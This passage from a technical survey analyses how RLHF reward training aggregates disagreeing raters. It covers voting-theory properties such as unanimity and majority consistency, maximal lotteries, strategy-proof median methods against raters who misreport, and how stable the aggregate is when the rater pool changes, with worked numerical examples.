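For raters with weight vectors, only the difference x between two responses matters. Hollender and Kraiczy's positive result is that a linear reward always respects unanimity in a hypothetical dataset where every x has length 1 and every direction of x is equally common, provided that at least two raters' weight vectors point in different directions. The loss need only be convex, non-decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero.

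The proof relies on the fact that, in this setting, if two reward vectors have the same length, the one at a smaller angle to a rater's weight vector has the lower loss for that rater. Suppose a fitted reward conflicts with a direction that all the raters prefer. Turning the reward towards that direction, without changing its length, can reduce its angle to every rater's weight vector at once. That lowers every rater's loss, so the original reward was not the best fit.

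Even if the directions are evenly distributed, unanimity can still fail when differences are larger in some directions than in others, as when their lengths follow an ellipse instead of a circle. A developer can fix the unequal lengths by rescaling each difference to length 1 before computing the loss. Uneven directions are harder to fix and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

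For the Bradley–Terry loss, one can work out exactly which rater this ideal dataset produces. Let q(x) be the share of raters who prefer direction x, and let σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). At the best fit θ, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

average of σ(⟨θ, x⟩)·x = average of q(x)·x,

where both averages run over all directions. By symmetry, the left side points along θ. On the right, each rater contributes the average of the directions that this rater prefers, which points along the rater's own weight vector v and has the same length for everyone. So θ points in the same direction as

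v₁/‖v₁‖ + v₂/‖v₂‖ + … + v_n/‖v_n‖.

On ideal data, then, standard training returns the average of the raters' weight vectors, once each has been scaled to length 1. This explains why unanimity holds, since an average of positive numbers is positive. It also suggests that majority consistency will fail.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove in their Theorem 5 that fitting a reward with any strictly convex loss of the kind used in standard reward training can fail to match the majority. They consider two camps of raters that each care about a different criterion. When the camps are equal in size, symmetry forces the best fit to weigh the two criteria equally. The best fit changes continuously with the camps' shares, so when one camp has slightly more than half the raters, the fitted weights are still nearly equal. A reward that always matched the majority would put no weight on the smaller camp's criterion.

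With the Bradley–Terry loss, the failure also occurs in pools that are far from evenly split. If 90% of raters care only about the first criterion and 10% only about the second, the fitted weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. Suppose response A is 1 point better than B on the first criterion and 10 points worse on the second. The reward model scores B higher, since 0.9 × 1 is less than 0.1 × 10, although 90% of raters prefer A.

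The version of majority consistency in Theorem 5 is the same as the decisive-rater condition. Ge and colleagues' version concerns a fixed list of responses, so many weight vectors may satisfy it. Hollender and Kraiczy require that, for every direction x, ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 whenever ⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for more than half the raters. Since x can be the difference between any two responses, a rater with weights θ shares every majority preference and is therefore decisive. Theorem 5 shows that standard training can miss such a rater even on ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, since it makes the result change abruptly when a camp's share passes 50%.

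### One label per comparison, or a majority vote

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails so many tests from voting theory. They answer that developers rarely collect several opinions on the same pair of responses. They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair, that different raters may label different pairs, that the labels may contain cycles, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

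Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and any response that beats every other gets the highest score. This is because with one label per pair, each response either wins or loses each comparison, so ranking by win rate is the same as ranking by number of wins. If the labels are consistent with some ranking of n responses, the scores reproduce that ranking, because the top response has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on.

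However, the "majority" in this theorem is the one rater who labelled the pair, not the whole pool. In the five-rater example above, suppose the developer draws a rater at random for each of the three pairs. B always beats C, and A has a 60% chance of beating each of the others.

| Result of the three labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| B beats both others | 40% | B |
| A beats both others | 36% | A |
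| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

The reward model matches the labels whenever they have a consistent order, but it puts A, the decisive raters' favourite, first in only 36% of cases, less often than it puts B first. If one random rater labelled all three pairs, A would come first 60% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the reward model fits its labels, but not that the labels represent the pool of raters.

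Xiao and colleagues' other proposal deals with this problem more directly. The developer asks several raters to compare each pair of responses and trains only on the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule from voting theory. In the five-rater example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce their labels to a majority vote, though usually to remove noise.

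Standard reward training satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity, but only if each response can have its own score. Ge and colleagues had earlier studied the same loss with linear rewards and reached a different result.

| Labels used in fitting | Any score for each response | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater's choice | Unanimity only | Neither |
| Majority vote on each pair | Both | Majority consistency only |

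Unanimity fails in the last cell because a majority vote records a 51% win the same way as a 100% win. Sometimes no weight vector can produce the majority's ranking, so a linear reward has to reverse at least one pair. If the method uses only the winner of each vote, it may reverse a pair that everyone agreed on. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear method that uses only majority results has this problem, whatever its loss function.

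None of this matters if the pool has a decisive rater. Ties aside, the majority-vote labels then match the labels this rater would have given, so fitting them is the same as fitting one perfectly consistent person. The fitted weights agree with the decisive rater on every pair in the data, and more pairs narrow the possible weights further. So the simplest way to train towards a decisive rater is to take a majority vote on each pair first.

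If the pool of raters splits 60 to 40 on a pair, a majority vote among five random raters matches the pool's majority only 68% of the time, and the developer pays for five labels instead of one.

### Repairs for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements with a linear reward, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule counts each response's majority wins, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses that some weight vector could put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most wins. Checking whether a response can take a place is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and ranking m responses takes at most about m² of these checks.

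The rule also guarantees that a response ranked first by more than half the raters comes first, and that the winner stays first if a rater moves it up. However, it can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of raters and a different one when they are combined. It also requires every rater's ranking to come from a weight vector. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, the rule may return nothing if that condition fails.

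That paper instead lets the reward depart from linearity and measures by how much. Each response c gets a score of ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c, where the correction ε_c is called slack. The basic linear program finds the weights θ and corrections ε_c with the smallest total slack. Every entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, and for each unanimous or majority preference, the preferred response must score higher by at least a small margin η. When the majority preferences contain a cycle, the program drops enough of them to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones, so it always has a solution.

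The slack belongs to particular responses, so the developer can only use θ to score new ones, and minimising total slack can produce a poor θ. In one of the paper's examples, four responses have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one rater ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimising total slack gives a slightly negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two. Another version of the program therefore adds a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, for each pair on which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. This version allows more total slack in return for a better θ, and in this example it finds the positive weight.

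The main experiment uses rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of public debate. The researchers sampled 500 of the 2,710 groups, for a total of 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features from a standard text-embedding model. They then counted how many unanimous and majority preferences the linear part of each method reversed, leaving out the slack.

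| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Other majority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |
| Least total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |

Reversals fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, a relative reduction of about 92%. The paper describes this as a 16.12% reduction, but 16.12 is the difference in percentage points. In simulations with 11 raters, 50 responses and 25 features, the version with the penalty also reversed the fewest preferences, and its advantage over Bradley–Terry fitting grew as the raters disagreed more.

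Reversing very few preferences in the real data doesn't show that the weights would predict a new group's majority, because the researchers counted reversals on the same preferences that the programs were set up to satisfy. A ranking of four statements amounts to three independent inequalities, so 500 rankings give about 1,500. A weight vector with 768 entries can typically satisfy roughly twice as many inequalities as it has entries, about 1,536, even when they are random. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority-vote labels would also have been a useful comparison, because the programs used those labels and the Bradley–Terry baseline did not.

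### Losses that target other voting rules

Linear programs are hard to combine with the usual way of training large neural networks, which adjusts millions of parameters in small steps along the slope of a loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep that procedure and change the loss. One of their losses targets the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. If Δ is the preferred response's lead in score, each vote adds

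1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

to the loss. For a small temperature τ, this is close to 0 when the model ranks the pair as the rater did and close to 1 when it doesn't, so the total approaches a count of contradicted votes. In the five-rater example, the order A, B, C contradicts four of the fifteen votes and B, A, C contradicts five, so the loss favours A. The Bradley–Terry penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as a contradicted rater's preferred response falls further behind.

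An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks, the best fit approaches the best ranking that the reward model can produce. With linear rewards, that ranking can still violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues found that the Kemeny rule can do so when it is restricted to rankings that linear rewards can produce.

Their other loss, meant to imitate the Copeland rule, uses a curve that flattens out for large leads in either direction, plus a small penalty on the size of the lead. Its guarantee is weaker. They prove that the best fit for any single pair favors the response the majority prefers. Bradley–Terry fitting has the same property and goes wrong only when it has to fit many pairs at once. If the curve becomes a sharp step and the penalty becomes negligible, this loss also counts contradicted votes, so it approaches the Kemeny rule instead of Copeland's. The two rules choose the same winner whenever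 some response beats all the others.

Both losses are nearly flat when the model is confidently right about a pair, as intended, but their main term is just as flat when the model is confidently wrong. Training could therefore get stuck on errors that Bradley–Terry fitting would correct. An and colleagues make no claims about how training behaves. They tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to its target ranking than Bradley–Terry fitting did. The Copeland loss usually found the right winner but was unreliable near ties.

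### Randomising when majorities cycle

All of these methods give each response one score, so none can match the majority on every pair in a cycle. In a symmetrical cycle, Bradley–Terry fitting gives every response the same score, and small chance differences in training then determine which one the language model produces most often. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose aiming instead for a maximal lottery, which the voting theorist Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s.

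A lottery assigns each response a probability. The majority margin between two responses is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if a response drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against a response drawn from any other lottery. A finite list of responses always has at least one maximal lottery, and a linear program can find one.

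If one response beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so it doesn't randomise when the list contains a decisive rater's clear favourite. In a cycle, the probabilities depend on the margins. Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. This lottery ties with A on average, because B's expected loss to A (1/2 × 10 = 5 points) equals C's expected gain (1/6 × 30 = 5 points). The three specialists' cycle among R0, R1 and R2 has equal margins, so each response gets 1/3.

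Maura-Rivero and colleagues point to a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and trains the language model to win such comparisons against versions of itself. They prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues specify that the match is exact for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

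Halpern and colleagues also report an argument for lotteries based on raters' total satisfaction. Suppose each rater privately scores responses from 0 to 1 and chooses between them by a Bradley–Terry formula, where η sets how sharply choices follow scores. Comparisons alone do not reveal the scores, so for large η any method can fall short of the best achievable total by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. Maximal lotteries do no worse than this. For Bradley–Terry training, the worst-case factor is at least η and may be as bad as a multiple of η².

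The drawback is that a lottery, unlike a rater, has no weight vector that a developer could inspect during a cycle, and two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, because the copies share its probability, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

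## Training on a median when raters may misreport

Raters who know that their choices shape a model may choose tactically. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the average towards their own, more moderate opinion. A rule for combining reports is strategy-proof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report.

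### Exaggeration on a single scale

Suppose three raters want responses of 90, 100 and 200 words. Their average is 130, but the rater who wants 200 can report 410 instead and bring the average to exactly 200. The same lie does not change the median, because any report above 100 leaves 100 in the middle. A report below 100 would only lower the median. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule "uncompromising" if people on one side of the result cannot move it by taking a more extreme position on that side.

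*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that medians are essentially the only strategy-proof rules when preferences are single-peaked. The proof covers rules that ask each voter only for a favourite position, treat all voters alike and never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Every such strategy-proof rule takes the median of the voters' favourites and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. For the three raters, two fixed ballots at 0 words would give a result of 90, the shortest length any of them wants. One fixed ballot at each end of the scale would give the ordinary median. Later work, such as *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021), calls the fixed ballots phantom voters.

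Adding one fixed ballot to an even-sized pool also makes the total odd, so the developer no longer needs to take a midpoint, which raters can manipulate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if two raters want 0 and 1, the rater at 0 can report −1 and move the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.

The median is also strategy-proof for raters who put non-negative weights on two criteria, because their preferences are single-crossing. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, a 2009 paper in *Theoretical Economics*, proves this result for single-crossing preferences. In the earlier pool with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on caution, the rater at 0.7 could claim 1 and the median would still be 0.4. Claiming 0.2 would lower the median to 0.3, farther from the rater's own 0.7. So when there is a single trade-off, the median rater is decisive and the other raters have no reason to lie.

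### Why the protection weakens with more criteria

For raters with ideal points on several criteria, the coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof if preferences are separable, meaning that the level a rater wants on one criterion does not depend on the levels of the others. Border and Jordan proved that, with separable preferences, every strategy-proof rule that chooses the raters' ideal point when they all share one must decide each criterion separately. If preferences can include even small interactions between criteria, the only such rules always choose the ideal point of one fixed rater.

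Interactions seem likely for response length. Suppose a rater wants 100 words of answer and 50 of caveats, but also wants the total to be near 150. Two other raters want a 150-word answer, one with no caveats and the other with 100 words of them. If everyone is honest, the medians are 150 words of answer and 50 of caveats. By asking for only 25 words of caveats, the first rater lowers the total from 200 to 175. If this rater's loss is the sum of the squared errors in answer, caveats and total, the lie reduces it from 5,000 to 3,750.

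Groups can manipulate the coordinate-wise median even when preferences are separable. The three raters with ideal points at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to their median, and they can get it by all reporting it. On a single scale, neither individuals nor groups can manipulate the median.

Border and Jordan also show that a strategy-proof rule whose result varies smoothly with the reports must either be constant or follow one voter. This rules out every weighted average that gives weight to at least two raters.

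### How raters can steer standard training

In the earlier example, five raters compared responses A, B and C, and standard training ranked B first because it had 7 wins to A's 6. The three helpfulness raters preferred A. If two of them had claimed to prefer C to B, B would have dropped to 5 wins and A would have come first, even though all five raters really prefer B to C.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem affects methods that estimate each rater's weights separately. In its example, one rater cares only about the first criterion, say helpfulness, and has weights (1, 0). The other cares only about the second, say caution, and has weights (0, 1). The two responses are a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0). The developer learns the reported weights exactly and picks the response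 with the higher total score.

| Helpfulness rater reports | Sum of reported weights | Total for a | Total for b | Chosen | Helpfulness rater's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honestly | (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | a | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 | b | 3/4 |

The helpfulness rater gains 1/4, and the caution rater's score falls from 1/2 to 0. The helpfulness rater can report (1, −1) just by labeling comparisons as if they disliked caution.

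Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't prevent this. MaxMin-RLHF, another method that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine, chooses the response whose lowest score from any rater is highest. If the other rater has weights (1/2, 1/2), honest reports lead to a, which gives both raters 1/2. If the helpfulness rater instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give that rater 0, and the method switches to b.

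A lie can harm the other raters much more than it benefits the liar. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on caution. One response scores 0.99 on helpfulness and zero on everything else. Another scores 0.01 on caution and 0.995 on formality, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about formality, the formal response wins by 0.995 to 0.99. The raters' true total falls from 0.99 to 0.01, while the eleventh rater gains only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to show that a single dishonest rater can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare. It works only because the other raters' combined weights barely match one large report. Limiting every rater's weights to the same total would prevent this particular attack.

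### The cost of ruling out manipulation completely

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no fully strategy-proof method with k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, measured as the raters' average score. With 100 raters, that limit is 1%, and collecting more data does not raise it.

The proof treats training as an election. Each response has its own feature, so raters' weights can produce any ranking. A rater gives their favourite response a weight of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and the rest weights close to 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof voting rule that can select three or more options must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose there are k raters, and this voter narrowly prefers a to b while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The rule picks a, which has a total score of about 1, although b has a total score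 of nearly k. A rule that can select at most two options does even worse when every rater gives both of them weights close to 0.

Choosing a rater at random does not avoid the limit. If the raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice, following any one of them yields a total of about 1, whereas the second choice would again have yielded nearly k.

This is a worst case over all possible pools, so a method can do better when preferences are restricted. For example, median training with two criteria and non-negative weights is strategy-proof without following a fixed rater.

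### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a method that is approximately strategy-proof under an extra assumption about the available responses. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.

Each rater compares n pairs of responses, and the developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's choices. Around each estimate, the developer then draws a confidence set containing all the weight vectors that remain plausible. Its radius is roughly

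√((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of criteria and δ is the accepted probability that some rater's reported weights fall outside their set. The set is narrow for criteria on which that rater's pairs differed a lot and wide for criteria on which they hardly differed.

Next, the developer takes one weight vector from each rater's set and computes the vectors' coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians. For each policy, meaning each way the model could respond to prompts, the developer then finds the lowest average score under any plausible median. The method returns the policy with the highest such score.

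Suppose three raters' plausible weights on caution run from 0.2 to 0.4, from −0.1 to 0.3 and from −0.5 to −0.3. The median could then be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. If policies range from −1 to 1 on caution, any level other than 0 might score badly because the median weight could have the opposite sign, so the method chooses 0.

This example also shows why the method is only approximately strategy-proof. Suppose the rater with the range from −0.1 to 0.3 has a true weight of 0.1. If they exaggerate until their range is 0.8 to 1.2, the plausible medians rise to between 0.2 and 0.4. The method then sets caution to 1, and this rater gains 0.1. With perfect estimates, they would have gained the same 0.1 by reporting honestly.

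### What the bounds say

With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain from misreporting is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

and lost welfare, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*.

C stands for constants, which may differ from term to term.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) | Error in estimating one rater's weights |
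| κᵢ | How poorly rater i's comparisons cover the policies the model could adopt |
| √(d · log(k/δ) / k) | Distance between the raters' median and their average |
| κ* | How poorly the least informative rater's comparisons cover the best policy |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound on the gain from misreporting. The bound also depends on which pairs each rater compares. If a rater's pairs typically differ by only 0.1 on caution and some policy can reach a caution level of 1, κᵢ is at least 10. The bound on the gain has to allow for every policy because a dishonest report might lead to any of them. The bound on welfare needs good coverage of only the best policy.

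Because the last welfare term contains a factor of k, doubling the number of raters doubles the term, and each rater would have to make about four times as many comparisons to compensate. The factor comes from a step in the proof that replaces the raters' true weights with their estimates one at a time and adds up the possible errors. It is probably larger than necessary, because the median on any one criterion cannot move further than the largest error in any rater's estimated weight on that criterion.

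The constants may matter more in practice. One of them, 2 + e^R + e^(−R), grows exponentially with R, the largest score a response can get. It is about 22 when R is 3 and 150 when R is 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. A large R requires more comparisons because a rater who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about the size of their weights. With a reward model's 4,096 learned features instead of a few named criteria, each rater would also need to label many thousands of pairs before the bound was useful.

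Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and does not test how tight the bounds are or how the method performs with real raters.

### When criteria trade off

The extra assumption is that the average feature vectors of the available policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The developer can then set each criterion anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy for a given median depends only on the signs of the weights, because it sets every criterion with a positive weight to its maximum and every criterion with a negative weight to its minimum.

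This makes the method exactly strategy-proof when the developer knows the reported weights. If the median has the same sign as a rater's true weight on a criterion, that rater already has the best possible outcome there. If the signs differ, exaggerating won't help, because the rater's report is already on the other side of zero from the median.

The assumption fails when increasing one quality reduces another. Suppose only two responses are available. Response A is 2.2 points more helpful than response B, but B is 1 point more cautious and 1 point briefer. Each rater's weights sum to 1.

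| Weights | Helpful | Cautious | Brief | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Second rater | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Third rater, honest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.36 |
| Median of honest reports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Third rater, dishonest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Median after the lie | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.12 |

Two of the three raters prefer A, and the median of honest reports also selects A. The third rater overturns the result by claiming not to care about helpfulness. This lie increases the median's distance from the third rater's true weights from 0.20 to 0.24, but it produces the response that the rater wants. A median that is strategy-proof for people who want it close to their own position may therefore not be strategy-proof for people who care about the model's responses.

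If the criteria were independent, as the hyperrectangle condition requires, the developer could offer a response as helpful as A and as cautious and brief as B. Either median would choose it, and the third rater would have no reason to lie. But raters who all want more helpfulness, caution and brevity would then have nothing to disagree about, and the developer would not need a summary of their feedback. The condition is more useful for stylistic criteria such as formality, where some raters want more and others less.

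### When the pool is skewed

The first term of the welfare bound shrinks as the number of raters grows because their median is supposed to approach their mean. For the median to exceed the mean by some amount t, at least half the raters must exceed the mean by t. The proof assumes that each rater's chance of doing so is well below one half, so half of a large pool will almost never do so.

That step is sound if the population's mean and median coincide, as they do in a symmetric pool. In a skewed pool, a rater may be more likely to fall on one side of the mean than the other, even by a clear margin. As raters are added, the sample median then approaches the population median, which differs from the mean. The bound therefore needs another term for that difference, which adding raters will not reduce.

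Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike long explanations, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% strongly like them, with a weight of 1. The median weight is −0.1 and the mean is 0.34. If length can range from 0 to 1, a developer using the median would choose 0, for an average score of 0, while a length of 1 would score 0.34. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't reduce this loss. A developer who wants to match the majority may not mind, since 60% of raters prefer the shorter response.

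With more criteria, the method can choose an outcome that is worse for every rater than another available one. Suppose a third of the raters have weights (3, −1, −1) on three independent stylistic criteria, another third have (−1, 3, −1), and the rest have (−1, −1, 3). The median weight on each criterion is −1, so the method sets all three to their minimum of 0 and every rater scores 0. Setting all three to their maximum of 1 would give every rater a score of 1. This pool meets the hyperrectangle condition, so honesty is still each rater's best strategy when the developer knows the weights exactly. The Stanford chapter on aggregation describes the same weakness in yes-or-no votes on separate issues, which generally do not guarantee Pareto efficiency.

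### The geometric median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study raters who want the summary to be as close as possible to their own target vector. They measure manipulation by dividing a rater's distance from the summary after an honest report by the smallest distance the rater could achieve by lying. In a simple case with three raters, one very far away, this ratio reaches about 1.15 under the geometric median. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large in other pools, so the geometric median isn't even approximately strategy-proof in general. The extreme cases require a target in a very precise location, and the researchers think such strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

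Large pools are better behaved. If the other raters' vectors are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five dimensions, the ratio is, with high probability, at most about 1 plus a quantity called the skewness. This depends on how quickly the average distance to the raters rises as one moves away from the geometric median in different directions. Let Λ be the curvature of the average distance in the direction where it is greatest, divided by the curvature where it is smallest. The skewness is at least

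(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

and at most Λ − 1. It is zero when the curvature is the same in all directions, at least 0.25 when Λ is 4, and at least 4.05 when Λ is 100.

Polarisation makes the curvature uneven. If raters disagree widely about caution but little about length, the geometric median moves more easily along the caution axis. Every rater pulls on the median with the same strength, so a rater who differs from it on both criteria can gain by reporting a position that directs more of that pull along the caution axis than their true position would. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised and the incentive grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that raters could end up ignoring every criterion except the most divisive one.

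The ratio can overstate the problem for a single rater. In a large pool, one person can move the geometric median only a tiny distance, so a high ratio is possible only for someone whose target is already very close to the median. Organised groups have more to gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran a simulation with 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional bell curve and gave 1% of the voting power to raters with a shared target. These raters gained more as the bell curve became more stretched.

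Stretching the space before taking the geometric median can weaken the pull along polarised criteria. But the right stretch depends on how much a rater cares about each criterion, so no single stretch can remove the incentive to misreport for all raters when their priorities differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable stretch always exists and how to compute it.

### Raters who want influence

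Hao and Duan's result looks like the opposite of Moulin's. In their model, raters repeatedly report the probability that one response is better than another. When the developer uses the median report, the model has an equilibrium in which all raters report the same arbitrary number, whatever they believe.

The difference arises because Moulin's voters care about the result, whereas Hao and Duan's raters want as much weight as possible in the aggregation over time. Under their median scheme, only the rater whose report is chosen gets any weight. If everyone else reports 0.7, a rater who believes 0.4 has no chance of being chosen by reporting it honestly, but has the same chance as the others by reporting 0.7. Honesty would still be the best strategy for a rater who cares only about bringing each median close to their own belief.

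Their alternative is a weighted average whose weights depend on past accuracy. After each round, the developer learns from customers which response was really better and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α · (the rater's average squared error in that round),

where α sets how harshly errors count. A rater who believes that a response has a 70% chance of being better minimises their expected squared error by reporting exactly 0.7, so honesty maximises their expected weight.

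Hao and Duan also prove that over T rounds with N raters, the total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T · ln N / 2). For 100 raters, this bound is about 0.46 per round after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000. With the plain average or the median, the excess per round need not shrink. Their simulation results are consistent with this, but Hao and Duan generated both the preferences and the correct answers at random instead of using real raters.

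This scheme suits raters who supply evidence about a question that later experience can settle. It is less suitable when raters disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for caution. It would then treat the majority choice of customers as the truth and steadily reduce the weight of an honest rater with minority priorities. A rater who cared more about the model's behaviour than their own standing could also exaggerate to shift the weighted average now, accepting a lower weight later.

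## How the summary moves when the rater pool changes

Rater pools rarely stay the same for long. Raters leave, the developer recruits in another country, or it decides to give some groups more weight. The summary must be able to move to represent new raters, but if a small change in the pool moves it a long way, the developer will struggle to defend either version as the raters' view.

### Newcomers at one extreme

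Suppose raters' preferred response lengths follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average rater, so the mean and the median are both 0. The developer replaces a share ε of the raters, picked at random, with newcomers who all want much longer responses. Half of the new pool must lie below the new median m, and everyone in that half is an original rater. The original raters now make up 1 − ε of the pool, so

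(1 − ε) · F(m) = 1/2,

where F(m) is the share of the original pool below m. With ε = 0.1, F(m) is 0.556 and the median moves 0.14 standard deviations. It makes no difference whether the newcomers sit at 10 or at 1,000. The mean moves by a full standard deviation if they sit at 10, and by 100 if they sit at 1,000.

The median moves further if everyone who leaves wanted short responses. F(m) is then 1/2 + ε, and the median shifts by 0.25. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) proves a general bound which implies that no other way of replacing 10% of this pool can move the median further. If the 10% who want the shortest responses leave and nobody replaces them, the median moves by 0.13 and the mean by 0.20.

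For small ε, random replacement moves the median by about ε/(2f), where f is the density of raters at the median. The median is therefore more stable when more raters are concentrated near it.

With several criteria, the different medians are no longer equally stable. Suppose the original pool follows the same bell curve independently on every criterion, and newcomers making up 10% of the enlarged pool are all very far away in the worst possible direction.

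| Largest shift, in standard deviations | One criterion | Two | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Geometric median | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Half-space median | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mean | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The coordinate-wise median can move 0.14 on every criterion at once, so the total distance grows with the square root of the number of criteria. The half-space figures come from Zhu and colleagues' bound, which stops growing after two dimensions.

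### A pool in two camps

When raters split into two groups with nobody near the middle, a small change in the pool can move the median much further than the mean, even though medians are known for stability. Suppose a share p of raters put 0.8 of their weight on caution and the rest put 0.2. The mean is 0.2 + 0.6p, so as p rises from 49% to 51%, the mean moves from 0.494 to 0.506. The median moves from 0.2 to 0.8, fifty times as far.

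Training can turn this into a large change in behaviour. If response A is 0.1 points more helpful than response B and 0.1 points less cautious, A leads by 0.06 under the first median and trails by 0.06 under the second. With β at 20, as in the earlier example of the training objective, the first median multiplies A's odds against B by 3.3 and the second by 0.3, so two raters in a hundred cause an elevenfold difference. With the mean, the same two raters change the odds by about 5%.

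The mean also reverses comparisons as the pool changes, but at different points. With the mean, a comparison that divides the raters at 0.3 reverses when the cautious camp reaches 17% of the pool, one that divides them at 0.5 reverses at 50%, and one that divides them at 0.7 reverses at 83%. The median reverses all three at 50%.

Any rule that always returns a decisive rater must make the same jump, because only raters at 0.2 are decisive when p is 49% and only raters at 0.8 are decisive when p is 51%. Because of this jump, Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable. They suggest that many developers may prefer to interpolate between the camps, as standard training does on their ideal data.

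Elections have the same discontinuity, and people mostly accept it. A developer who treats raters as an authority could accept it too, but would need to know which camp is larger. If 51% of a population is in the cautious camp, a random sample of 1,000 raters has about a 25% chance of lacking a cautious majority. With 10,000 raters, the chance is about 2%.

Errors in the estimated weights blur the gap between the camps, which makes the jump look smaller. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median of the estimates moves from 0.41 to 0.59 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8.

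A developer can work out in advance how safe a decisive rater's position is. Suppose the rater has half-space depth q, and newcomers make up a share x of the enlarged pool. Every closed half-space containing the rater still holds at least q(1 − x) of the pool, so the rater stays decisive as long as

x ≤ 1 − 1/(2q),

wherever the newcomers sit. In the earlier pool with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 on caution, the rater at 0.3 has a depth of 60% and can withstand newcomers up to a sixth of the enlarged pool. A member of a 51% camp can withstand only 2%.

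### Breakdown points

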